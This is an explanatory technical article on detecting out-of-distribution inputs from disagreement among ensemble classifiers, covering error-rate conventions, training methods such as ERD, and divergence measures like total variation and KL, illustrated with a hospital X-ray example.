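# Detecting novel inputs from disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers: measures, averaging and thresholds

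## Novel inputs, ensembles and the decision to flag

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its measured accuracy holds for inputs from the distribution that produced those examples, which are called in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection is the task of recognising them while the classifier is in use. One approach is to train an ensemble of K classifiers, called members, for the same task, run all of them on the input, and measure how much their predictions differ.

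Inputs whose true class was absent from training cause the most trouble. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, illustrate this with an imagined hospital that is badly short of doctors. One system diagnoses patients from X-rays as they arrive. A second system runs at the end of each week to detect outbreaks of new disease variants. Experts examine and label the images it flags, and the hospital adds them to the training data of both systems. A frontal chest X-ray showing a new kind of pneumonia is hard to detect because it shares most of its features with X-rays of known conditions and differs only in small details, which makes it near OOD. A holiday photograph uploaded by mistake would be far OOD and much easier to detect.

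### Why an unknown disease gets a confident label

Most neural-network classifiers compute one raw score z(c) for each class c and turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all classes j.

Suppose the hospital's classifier has three classes: healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis. Raw scores of 2.89, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 18, 1 and 1, so the softmax output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

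The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, with no entry for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of −7.11, −10 and −10 give exactly the same output as before, although one might want to read them as weak evidence for every class. The 0.90 is therefore at best the probability of the first class given that the true class is one of the three. Training does not correct this, because no training example belongs to a disease outside the list. If the new pneumonia produces the same shadows that the network learned to associate with bacterial pneumonia, the raw score for bacterial pneumonia rises as it would for a real case.

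Ensembles partly solve this problem. The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Every member trains on the whole training set, but with different random initial weights and a different random order of examples. The suggested default is five members, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their softmax outputs. The members end up with different weights, but training on the labels pushes them towards the same answer for inputs like the training data. Nothing pushes them to agree on other inputs, so their answers there may differ.

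The members of an ensemble may also agree on a novel input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and ran them on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. The networks disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Independent random starts don't ensure disagreement when a novel input closely resembles one known class, as it does in the hospital.

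Two quantities from information theory recur in nearly every score. Entropy measures how spread out a single probability vector p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

For (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) it is 0.394. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it reaches its maximum, ln 3 = 1.099, when all are equally likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two vectors:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln( p(c) / q(c) ).

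KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), KL(p‖q) is 0.551 and KL(q‖p) is 0.751. Because the order matters, a paper that uses KL divergence has to state it.

### The decision rule and its error rates

A detector assigns each input x a score s(x), where a higher score means x is more likely to be OOD. It flags x if s(x) > t, where t is the threshold. Țifrea and colleagues treat this as an ordinary hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that x is ID, and the detector rejects it when the score is too large.

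Two rates describe how well the rule works at a given t. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. In an invented example, five ID inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Threshold t | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
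| 0.40 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold t never reduces the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC is also the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input scores higher in 16 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 16.5/20 = 0.825. A score unrelated to whether an input is OOD has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

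AUROC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. This also limits its use as a guide to practice, because a hospital has to run its detector at a single threshold t.

### Which class is "positive"

Many papers report true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR), but which class counts as positive varies from paper to paper. If OOD is the positive class, the TPR is the detection rate and the FPR is the false alarm rate. If ID is the positive class, the TPR is the share of ID inputs that the detector lets through, and the FPR is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly lets through.

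"FPR at 95% TPR" therefore has two readings. If OOD is the positive class, it is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. If ID is positive, it is the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector keeps 95% of ID inputs. These figures belong to different thresholds, and converting one into the other requires the whole ROC curve. They can differ widely, as the nine scores above show, although with so few scores the example has to use 80% TPR instead of 95%. With OOD as positive, catching at least 80% of the four OOD inputs means catching all four, which requires t below 0.2 and gives an FPR of 60%. With ID as positive, t = 0.40 keeps four of the five ID inputs and misses one of the four OOD inputs, for an FPR of 25%. AUROC does not depend on which class is called positive, provided that the direction of the score is reversed when the classes are swapped.

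Țifrea and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, a convention used from here on. Besides AUROC, their main measure is the true negative rate at 95% TPR, which is the share of ID inputs left unflagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. One of their baselines is an ordinary five-member ensemble trained on five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested with the other five as novel classes. Although its AUROC was 0.80, its true negative rate was only 0.39, so catching 95% of the novel-class images meant flagging 61% of the familiar ones.

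### From choosing questions to flagging inputs

Disagreement scores came to OOD detection from active learning, where the problem is to decide which unlabelled examples are worth paying a person to label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training an even number of learners on the same labelled data, then requesting the label of an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. An input that splits the committee evenly should also roughly halve the version space, which is the set of all learners that fit the labels so far. Either label then rules out about half of the remaining learners, and the information gained per query approaches one bit as the committee grows.

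The simplest test case was a game of guessing a hidden number between 0 and 1, where each question gets the answer "higher" or "lower". Most randomly chosen questions soon fall outside the interval that could still contain the number, so their answers add no information and the error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of questions. When the committee chooses the questions, the error shrinks exponentially.

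Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, carried the idea over to classifiers that output probabilities, and applied it to labelling words with their parts of speech. A year later Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, set out the measure behind it, vote entropy. Each member votes for its most probable class. If V(c) is the number of votes for class c, the score is

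D = −(1 / ln K) Σ (V(c)/K) ln( V(c)/K ).

The disagreement D is 0 when all members vote alike and 1 when every member votes differently. In one variant, the learner requests a label whenever D exceeds a threshold, which applies the decision rule above to choosing examples to label. The committee methods needed between 18,000 and 25,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy, compared with 98,000 when training on every example in sequence.

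*Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) shows what a single model's doubt can miss, using coins whose chance of heads depends on their colour. Four committee members estimate that chance at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 for red coins, and at 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for blue. The members' own entropies average 0.98 for red and 0.99 for blue (in bits, where a fair coin has entropy 1), so the colours are almost indistinguishable by that measure. But all four members predict heads for red, a vote entropy of 0, while they split two against two on blue, a vote entropy of 1. The next toss of a red coin is hard to predict, but more data would probably not change the committee's prediction, whereas it might for blue. Most of the later arguments about scores rely on this distinction between doubt that members share and disagreement between them.

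In a footnote to the same article, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan mention an alternative measure, the KL divergence of the members from their mean, and credit its use for this purpose to a 1998 paper by McCallum and Nigam. They were unsure that it had any advantage over the simpler vote entropy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also define disagreement this way in a footnote to the deep ensembles paper, as the sum of KL(p‖m) over the members, where p is a member's prediction and m is the ensemble's average prediction. They used it only to pick out images for inspection, and their main test on unknown classes used the entropy of the average prediction. On the NotMNIST letters, that entropy rose with the number of members, and much faster than it did for Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation because it makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off some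 of its units.

The theory borrowed from active learning does not imply that a committee will disagree about a patient with an unlisted disease. Seung and colleagues assumed that some learner in the version space matches the true rule perfectly, and that the only problem is finding it. No member can be right about such a patient, because the correct answer is not among the options. Experiments have to show whether the members disagree, and the result depends heavily on how they were trained.

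### Four inputs and four choices

Four made-up inputs will serve to compare the scores. Each goes to three members, and each member outputs probabilities for the same three classes.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Q | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
| R | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) |
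| S | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |

P is a routine case, with the members confident and unanimous. Q could be a blurred X-ray of a known condition, with every member equally unsure. The members are as confident on R as on P, but each chooses a different class. All three choose the first class on S, so counting votes shows no disagreement, although their confidence in that class ranges from 0.50 to 0.90.

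The table gives only the predictions, which are all that a prediction-based detector can use. P might equally be a new disease that all three members misclassify in the same way. If so, no formula applied to these numbers can distinguish it from the routine case.

The first choice is the ensemble's members, because a score can only reveal differences that training has produced. The second is the measure, the formula that turns probabilities into an amount of difference or doubt. The third is how to combine the members. One can compare them pair by pair and average the results, or average their predictions and apply the measure once. For an input like R, it matters whether the averaging happens before or after the measure is applied. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), whose survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty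 estimates, treat making an ensemble and measuring its uncertainty as largely separate matters, so that almost any measure can be used with almost any ensemble. Some of those pairings may still work poorly.

The threshold t has to be chosen last because it is in the units of the score. Entropy over three classes can reach 1.099, while normalised vote entropy has a maximum of 1 and, with three members, takes only three values. A threshold of 0.6 on the first therefore doesn't determine the right threshold for the second, and any change to the members, the measure or the combination requires a new t.

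## Training members that can disagree

If all members of an ensemble are identical, they agree on every input, and no measure of disagreement or threshold can separate the novel inputs from the rest. Real ensembles are never quite that uniform, but they can come close. Țifrea and colleagues trained small networks on two-dimensional data sets from different random starts and often got classifiers they call "strikingly similar".

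Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) found something similar at a larger scale in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their baseline ensemble had five members that shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in the random seed used to train the last two layers. On ordinary validation images, the five members together chose an average of 1.05 different classes per image, where 1 means complete agreement. On photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the average rose only to 1.23. Such close agreement is less surprising when members share most of their weights, but sharing a pretrained network is common practice.

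### Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels

Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD), the method that Țifrea and colleagues propose, makes the members differ by giving each of them different labels to learn. It has five steps:

1. Train one classifier on the labelled training set in the usual way.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled inputs that contains some novel ones. Nobody needs to know which ones they are.
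3. Pick K different classes at random, one for each member.
4. For each member, copy the trained classifier, give the whole batch that member's class as its label, and fine-tune the copy on the training set and the batch together.
5. Stop when accuracy on a held-out set of labelled ID inputs starts to fall, and keep the version with the highest accuracy.

In the hospital, member 1 might receive the week's X-rays all labelled "healthy", member 2 the same X-rays labelled "bacterial pneumonia", and member 3 "tuberculosis". If one of the patients has tuberculosis, members 1 and 2 have the wrong label for that X-ray, but the training set contains many similar X-rays with the correct label, which pull their predictions back towards tuberculosis. The training set has no correctly labelled X-rays of the new pneumonia, so each member can quickly learn its arbitrary label for a patient who has it.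 If training stops at the right time, the members agree on the tuberculosis patient but give three different answers for the patient with the new disease, as on input R.

If fine-tuning continues too long, members 1 and 2 also memorise the wrong label for the tuberculosis patient. They then start to mislabel held-out patients with known conditions, so a fall in validation accuracy is a sign to stop fine-tuning.

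Țifrea and colleagues tracked this order of learning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the digits 0–4 as known classes and 5–9 as novel ones. The network learned the arbitrary label on the novel digits first, and validation accuracy began to fall after seven epochs (passes through the data). In the split CIFAR-10 data, the novel photographs look more like the known ones, so the training labels also influence predictions on them and slow the learning of the arbitrary label. Validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 8, before the network had learned the arbitrary label on all the novel images, so the members still agreed on some of them.

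### What the proof assumes

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists in a simplified setting. The network has two layers and starts from random weights, and the data form tight, well-separated clusters of similar size. With high probability, there is a point in training at which the network has learned the training set and the arbitrary label on the novel inputs, but not the wrong labels on the ID inputs. The proof relies on a theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak that networks stopped early do not fit wrong labels if these are a small enough minority in each cluster.

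The proof requires that at most 1/(4(C − 1)) of a cluster have wrong labels, where C is the number of classes. For five classes, the limit is 6.25%. In the split CIFAR-10 experiment, each known class has 4,000 training images and 500 images in the batch. When the arbitrary label is wrong for a class, 500 of its 4,500 images are mislabelled, or about 11%. The method still worked, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but the proof doesn't explain the paper's main result.

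Another assumption, which matters more for the hospital, is that no novel input lies in a cluster of known inputs whose label differs from the arbitrary one. If X-rays of the new pneumonia fall among those of bacterial pneumonia, the assumption fails for every member whose arbitrary label is not bacterial pneumonia. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near OOD inputs, which are the ones the method is meant to catch.

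### How much ERD gains

The main experiments used K = 3 members, each a ResNet20 (a small image-recognition network), while the ordinary ensembles had five members. Half of each batch was ID and half was OOD, and the test inputs were new images from the same sources in the same proportions. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

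| Known inputs | OOD inputs | Ordinary ensemble | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 / 12% | 1.00 / 0% | 0.99 / 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.92 / 22% | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.84 / 52% | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% |
| SVHN, 5 classes | SVHN, other 5 | 0.92 / 31% | 0.81 / 60% | 0.95 / 27% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | CIFAR-10, other 5 | 0.80 / 61% | 0.85 / 57% | 0.89 / 43% |
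| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | CIFAR-100, other 50 | 0.78 / 65% | 0.66 / 87% | 0.81 / 59% |

ERD beat the ordinary ensemble in every row, but it had the advantage of training on a batch that contained the classes it later had to detect. A useful control is the binary classifier, a single network trained with early stopping to tell the training set from the batch. On far OOD inputs it did at least as well as ERD, so those results give little evidence about the value of disagreement. On split CIFAR-10 it reached 0.85, which suggests that much of ERD's gain there comes from access to the batch. On the other two splits, the binary classifier did worse than the ordinary ensemble, while ERD did better. The evidence for ERD comes mainly from these near OOD results, and even there a false alarm rate of 43% or 59% would be hard for a hospital to tolerate.

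On split CIFAR-10, ensembles of two and three members both scored 0.89, and an ensemble of five scored 0.93. Training five members from random weights on the same mixture raised the score to 0.96, but took much longer than fine-tuning.

ERD's results on medical images are mixed. Across a benchmark of X-ray and retinal images, its average AUROC was 0.91, against 0.85 for the best earlier method, but that average includes easy cases such as images of a different part of the body. At detecting new diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a five-member ERD ensemble scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. On a second X-ray collection it scored 0.77. These two tests are the closest to the hospital example, and a hospital can't rely on ERD without a local trial.

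ERD also needs novel inputs in the batch, because otherwise nothing trains the members to disagree about them. Țifrea and colleagues tested ERD on inputs that differed from those in the batch, but these were corrupted versions of the same novel classes, so the test doesn't show that ERD would detect a second unknown disease. The method works offline because fine-tuning, which took only about five minutes on two graphics processors, can't start until the batch is complete. It therefore suits the hospital's weekly search for outbreaks but can't be used to check patients as they arrive.

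### Too little disagreement, and too much

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (Yu and Aizawa, 2019) used an unlabelled batch in this way before ERD did. Its method uses a single network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads first learn the labelled data. Fine-tuning then alternates between a step that trains on labelled data alone and a step that also pushes the heads apart on the unlabelled batch. The second step raises the entropy of the first head's prediction, making it less certain, and lowers the entropy of the second head's prediction. The pushing stops when the entropy gap, averaged over the batch, reaches a margin of 1.2.

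The method was almost perfect on its original benchmarks. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and shrunken photographs from a subset of ImageNet as OOD inputs, it reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.962 for an earlier ensemble of five networks. But when Țifrea and colleagues ran it on split CIFAR-10, it scored 0.69, while the ordinary ensemble scored 0.80. The heads disagreed too little on the novel classes, so the scores of novel and ID inputs overlapped heavily. The method did this poorly even though Țifrea and colleagues tuned it with test OOD data, which a real user wouldn't have. Yu and Aizawa had also tuned it with OOD data, using 1,000 labelled images from each known and each OOD data set.

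The fixed margin can cause the opposite failure when novel inputs are rare. With 100 classes, the entropy gap on one input can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6. If 500 of the 9,500 images in a batch are novel, even the largest possible gap on all of them adds only 0.24 to the batch average. The average can reach the margin of 1.2 only if the heads disagree on ID images too. Yu and Aizawa's measurements fit this arithmetic. When the batch had 9,000 ID and 9,000 OOD images, the average gap was 0.05 on ID images and 3.08 on OOD images. With only 500 OOD images, the gap on ID images rose to 1.08. The detection error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the best threshold, rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. That is still low, but these OOD images were easy to detect.

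### Disagreement without a batch of novel inputs

Scalable Ensemble Diversification, the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, removes the need for a batch by making members disagree on hard examples from the training set. It builds on an earlier penalty for pairs of members. Let a be the probability that one member gives to its own top class, and b the probability that the other member gives to the same class. The penalty is

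−ln( a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) ).

For members 1 and 2 on input P, a and b are both 0.90 and the penalty is 1.71. On input R, b is 0.05 and the penalty falls to 0.15. If the penalty applied equally to every training example, it would work directly against learning the correct labels. The method therefore weights each example by the ensemble's loss (prediction error) on it, divided by the square of the average loss in the current group of examples. An example with four times the average loss has a weight of 2 early in training, when the average is 2, and a weight of 8 later, when the average has fallen to 0.5. Disagreement therefore concentrates on hard examples, mostly after the members have learned the easy ones. To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to one random pair of members.

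On two collections of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, iNaturalist and OpenImages, the five members now chose 4.68 and 4.11 different classes on average, against 1.36 on ordinary validation images. AUROC was 0.977 and 0.941, compared with 0.958 and 0.911 for the seed-only ensemble scored by the top probability of its average prediction. However, the new method lowered accuracy on known classes from 85.5% to 82.9%. The older approach, which applies the penalty to a separate set of OOD images, reached almost the same AUROC (0.971 and 0.939) and kept 85.2% accuracy. So the new method's main advantage for detecting novel classes is that it doesn't need that separate set for training. It still relied on OOD data for selection, because the reported ensembles were those that performed best on the OOD test sets.

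In the same study, the members of the version that best detected corrupted images disagreed too much for it to be useful as a classifier. They chose five different classes even on ordinary validation images, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%. It still ranked corrupted images somewhat above clean ones (AUROC 0.681 for mild corruption), but anyone using such an ensemble needs a separate classifier for the predictions. Yu and Aizawa suggest the same for their method, which lowered accuracy by about 5%.

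### Large and pretrained models

Several studies have found that disagreement shrinks as models grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one ensemble member. Larger groups disagreed less because averages over many networks resemble each other. The AUROC for detecting SVHN images also fell modestly.

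Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network works like such a team, averaging many internal parts into one output, but his experiments don't settle whether this is true. In one experiment, he trained ensembles of ten small networks of various widths on MNIST digits. As the networks became wider, disagreement fell and accuracy stayed about the same, but the AUROC for telling digits from images of clothing rose slightly. Disagreement can fall without lowering the AUROC because the AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Halving every score, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold t chosen for the narrower networks would then miss many OOD inputs.

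For language models, the most detailed measurements of disagreement come from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026). The paper compared the next-token predictions of models of similar size, most of which differed only in their random seed. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. Models ten times larger therefore disagree 17% to 37% less. The paper estimates that the models' avoidable error falls faster than this, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of it. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text. This is encouraging for OOD detection, although the paper did not test that directly.

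Shared training does more damage than size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a partly trained model into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. If b/T is the fraction of training completed before the split, the share of disagreement lost was about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between independently trained models, and splitting with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. These results suggest that fine-tuning one language model several times may produce an ensemble whose members disagree much less than independently trained models would. The experiments measured text prediction, so they aren't conclusive for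 classifiers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mühlematter and others that found good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification, though it compared them with other ensembles fine-tuned from a shared model.

Ensemble members can also agree too much for reasons other than size and shared weights. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks for graph-structured data converged to very similar predictions from independent initializations, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If the training objective fully determines the predictor, disagreement vanishes. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects noise left over from the random initial weights. In either case, the amount of disagreement need not match how much the ensemble doesn't know.

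Members should therefore differ in more than their seed. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five output heads with varied settings gave a better disagreement signal than fifteen identical ones. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) goes further and compares language models from different families. Using a general penalty to make members disagree is less promising. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried one, disagreement rose, but the individual members became worse and most of the benefit to the ensemble's predictions disappeared. ERD starts all its members from one trained classifier but gives them conflicting labels on a batch that includes novel inputs, so most of the added disagreement can fall on novel inputs, where it helps detection.

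### A check before choosing a score

Whatever the training method, it is worth checking whether the members disagree more on novel inputs than on known ones before comparing formulas. A simple way is to leave one known class out of training and treat it as novel. The hospital could train its members without any tuberculosis X-rays, compute disagreement scores for those X-rays and for held-out X-rays of the remaining conditions, and plot a histogram of each set on the same axis. With ERD, some of the tuberculosis X-rays go into the unlabelled batch and the rest are used for the plot.

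If both histograms are concentrated near zero, the members are too alike and need more varied training. If both are spread over high values, the members also disagree about familiar inputs, so fine-tuning should stop earlier or the diversity penalty should be weaker. The members are trained well enough to continue when the ID scores are mostly low and the stand-in scores are mostly high, even if the two overlap somewhat.

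The stand-in should resemble the remaining classes about as closely as a real novelty would, since any ensemble will seem to work on an easy one. Repeating the check with several left-out classes makes the result less dependent on one lucky choice. The plot must use different ID inputs from those reserved for setting the threshold, because the hospital will use the plot to help choose an ensemble.

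## Measuring how far two predictions differ

Most measures of disagreement compare two ensemble members at a time. They take the members' probability vectors for one input, p and q, and return a single number, which the detector can later average over all pairs. Different measures ignore different information in the vectors, and two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Five ways to compare two probability vectors

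Label mismatch is 1 if p and q have different top classes and 0 if they have the same one. It works even for classifiers that output only a label, but it ignores confidence. The predictions (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) and (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) get the maximum score of 1 although they are nearly identical.

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

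Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two members give to any group of classes. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 when no class receives probability from both members. On input R, member 1 gives the first class 0.90 and member 2 gives it 0.05. No group of classes has a larger gap, so the total variation is 0.85. ERD, the fine-tuning method described earlier, uses total variation, though Țifrea and colleagues expected other distances to work about as well.

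Squared distance is Σ (p(c) − q(c))² and ranges from 0 to 2. Squaring gives large differences on single classes more weight than small differences spread over many classes. Suppose one member divides its probability equally among 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and another divides its probability equally among the other 500. The predictions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1, but the squared distance is only 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.004.

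KL(p‖q), defined earlier, is the expected extra log loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are p. It has no upper limit, and swapping p and q usually changes its value.

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both complications by comparing each prediction with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

*Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes that the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the midpoint m minus the average entropy of p and q. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) proves this briefly by noting that m(c) is at least half of p(c), so the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 2.

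The table applies the five measures to the four example inputs, with the lower-numbered member as p.

| Pair | Label mismatch | Total variation | Squared distance | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, any pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, any pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, any pair | 1 | 0.85 | 1.445 | 2.457 | 2.457 | 0.463 |
| S, members 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 |
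| S, members 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| S, members 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Label mismatch is zero for S because all three members predict the same class. Every other measure places S between the unanimous inputs and R, which seems right because the members differ in the probability they assign to that class.

None of the five measures can distinguish Q from P, because for each input all members make the same prediction. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two ensembles. In one, every member gives all classes equal probability, while in the other, each member is certain but equal numbers of members choose each class. Both ensembles have the same average prediction, but only the second shows disagreement. The hospital wants a score of 0 if Q is a blurred X-ray of a known condition, but if Q shows a new disease that leaves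 every member equally unsure, a disagreement score will miss it.

The measures also treat all classes as equally different. If one member predicts bacterial pneumonia and another predicts tuberculosis, they get the same score as if the other had predicted healthy lungs, although the second disagreement may matter much more to the patient.

Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality (*Data Assimilation*, 2015), so the distance from member 1 to member 3 can't be more than the distance from 1 to 2 plus that from 2 to 3. On S the two sides are equal (0.40 = 0.30 + 0.10). Squared distance violates the inequality (0.240 > 0.135 + 0.015), as do KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, although the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence satisfies it. A detector doesn't need this property, because it only needs a score that gives a useful ranking and a threshold.

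### When a probability is close to zero

KL divergence depends heavily on probabilities that are too small to have much effect on the other measures. Suppose one member predicts p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another predicts q = (0.949, 0.05, 0.001). Both give healthy lungs the highest probability, and they differ mainly in how low a probability they give tuberculosis, the third class. If the last entry of q falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 and the difference moves to the first class, KL(p‖q) rises from about 0.15 to 0.38 nats, while the total variation distance rises only from 0.049 to 0.050.

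| Measure | q(3) = 0.001 | q(3) = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.148 | 0.377 |

KL(p‖q) more than doubles, while the other values barely change. Each further hundredfold cut in q(3) adds 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.230. If q(3) reaches zero, KL(p‖q) is infinite, which can happen because a computer rounds a small enough softmax output to exactly zero.

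The change is large enough to reverse a ranking. This pair now has a KL(p‖q) of 0.377, higher than the 0.368 for members 1 and 3 on input S, even though the pair on S is eight times as far apart by total variation. A detector using KL in this direction could flag a routine X-ray before S only because one member gave tuberculosis a needlessly low probability.

Training barely constrains such small values. For a healthy patient, the two versions of q have log losses of 0.0523 and 0.0513, so the training objective hardly distinguishes them. Two networks trained with different seeds might easily produce values that differ by a factor of a hundred.

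Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single rare class can dominate an average of KL divergences and narrow the gap between ID and OOD scores. They expect the problem to be worse on shifted data, where ensemble members extrapolate differently. But they regard this fragility as a trade-off for sensitivity, since KL also responds most strongly to real differences, and they do not claim that Jensen–Shannon divergence detects OOD inputs better. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) makes a similar trade-off when comparing predictions with true labels. It describes Jensen–Shannon as handling small probabilities better but still uses KL as its main distance.

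A low KL divergence guarantees a low total variation (TV). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) includes Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), among the standard results it collects. For members 1 and 2 on S, the bound is 0.34 and the actual distance is 0.30. The bound is useless once KL reaches 2, because total variation can't exceed 1. For larger values, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), is better. It gives 0.96 for a pair on R, where the actual distance is 0.85. A low total variation does not guarantee a low KL divergence, since, as the tuberculosis example shows, a total variation of 0.05 is compatible with a KL divergence of any size above a small minimum.

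The sum of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) is symmetric but still has no upper limit. The usual fix is clipping, which raises every probability below a small value ε to ε and then rescales the vector to sum to 1. With ε = 0.001, both versions of q give a KL divergence of 0.148, and the ranking above returns to normal.

With clipping, the KL divergence depends on ε. Its largest possible value is roughly ln(1/ε), which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 11.5 for ε = 0.00001, so a threshold t that suits one ε may be wrong for the other. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) notes that it is hard to choose ε and harder to make everyone use the same one, and considers bounded measures instead. The right ε also depends on the number of classes. A value of 0.001 is negligible with three classes, but it is the average class probability with ImageNet's 1,000, so clipping there would erase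 most of the prediction. A hospital that uses KL should therefore record ε and the order of the two predictions along with the threshold.

### Measures derived from a loss

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of disagreement measures from scoring rules, which are functions that assign a loss to a forecast once the true class is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by announcing what they believe, and strictly proper if any other announcement gives a higher expected loss.

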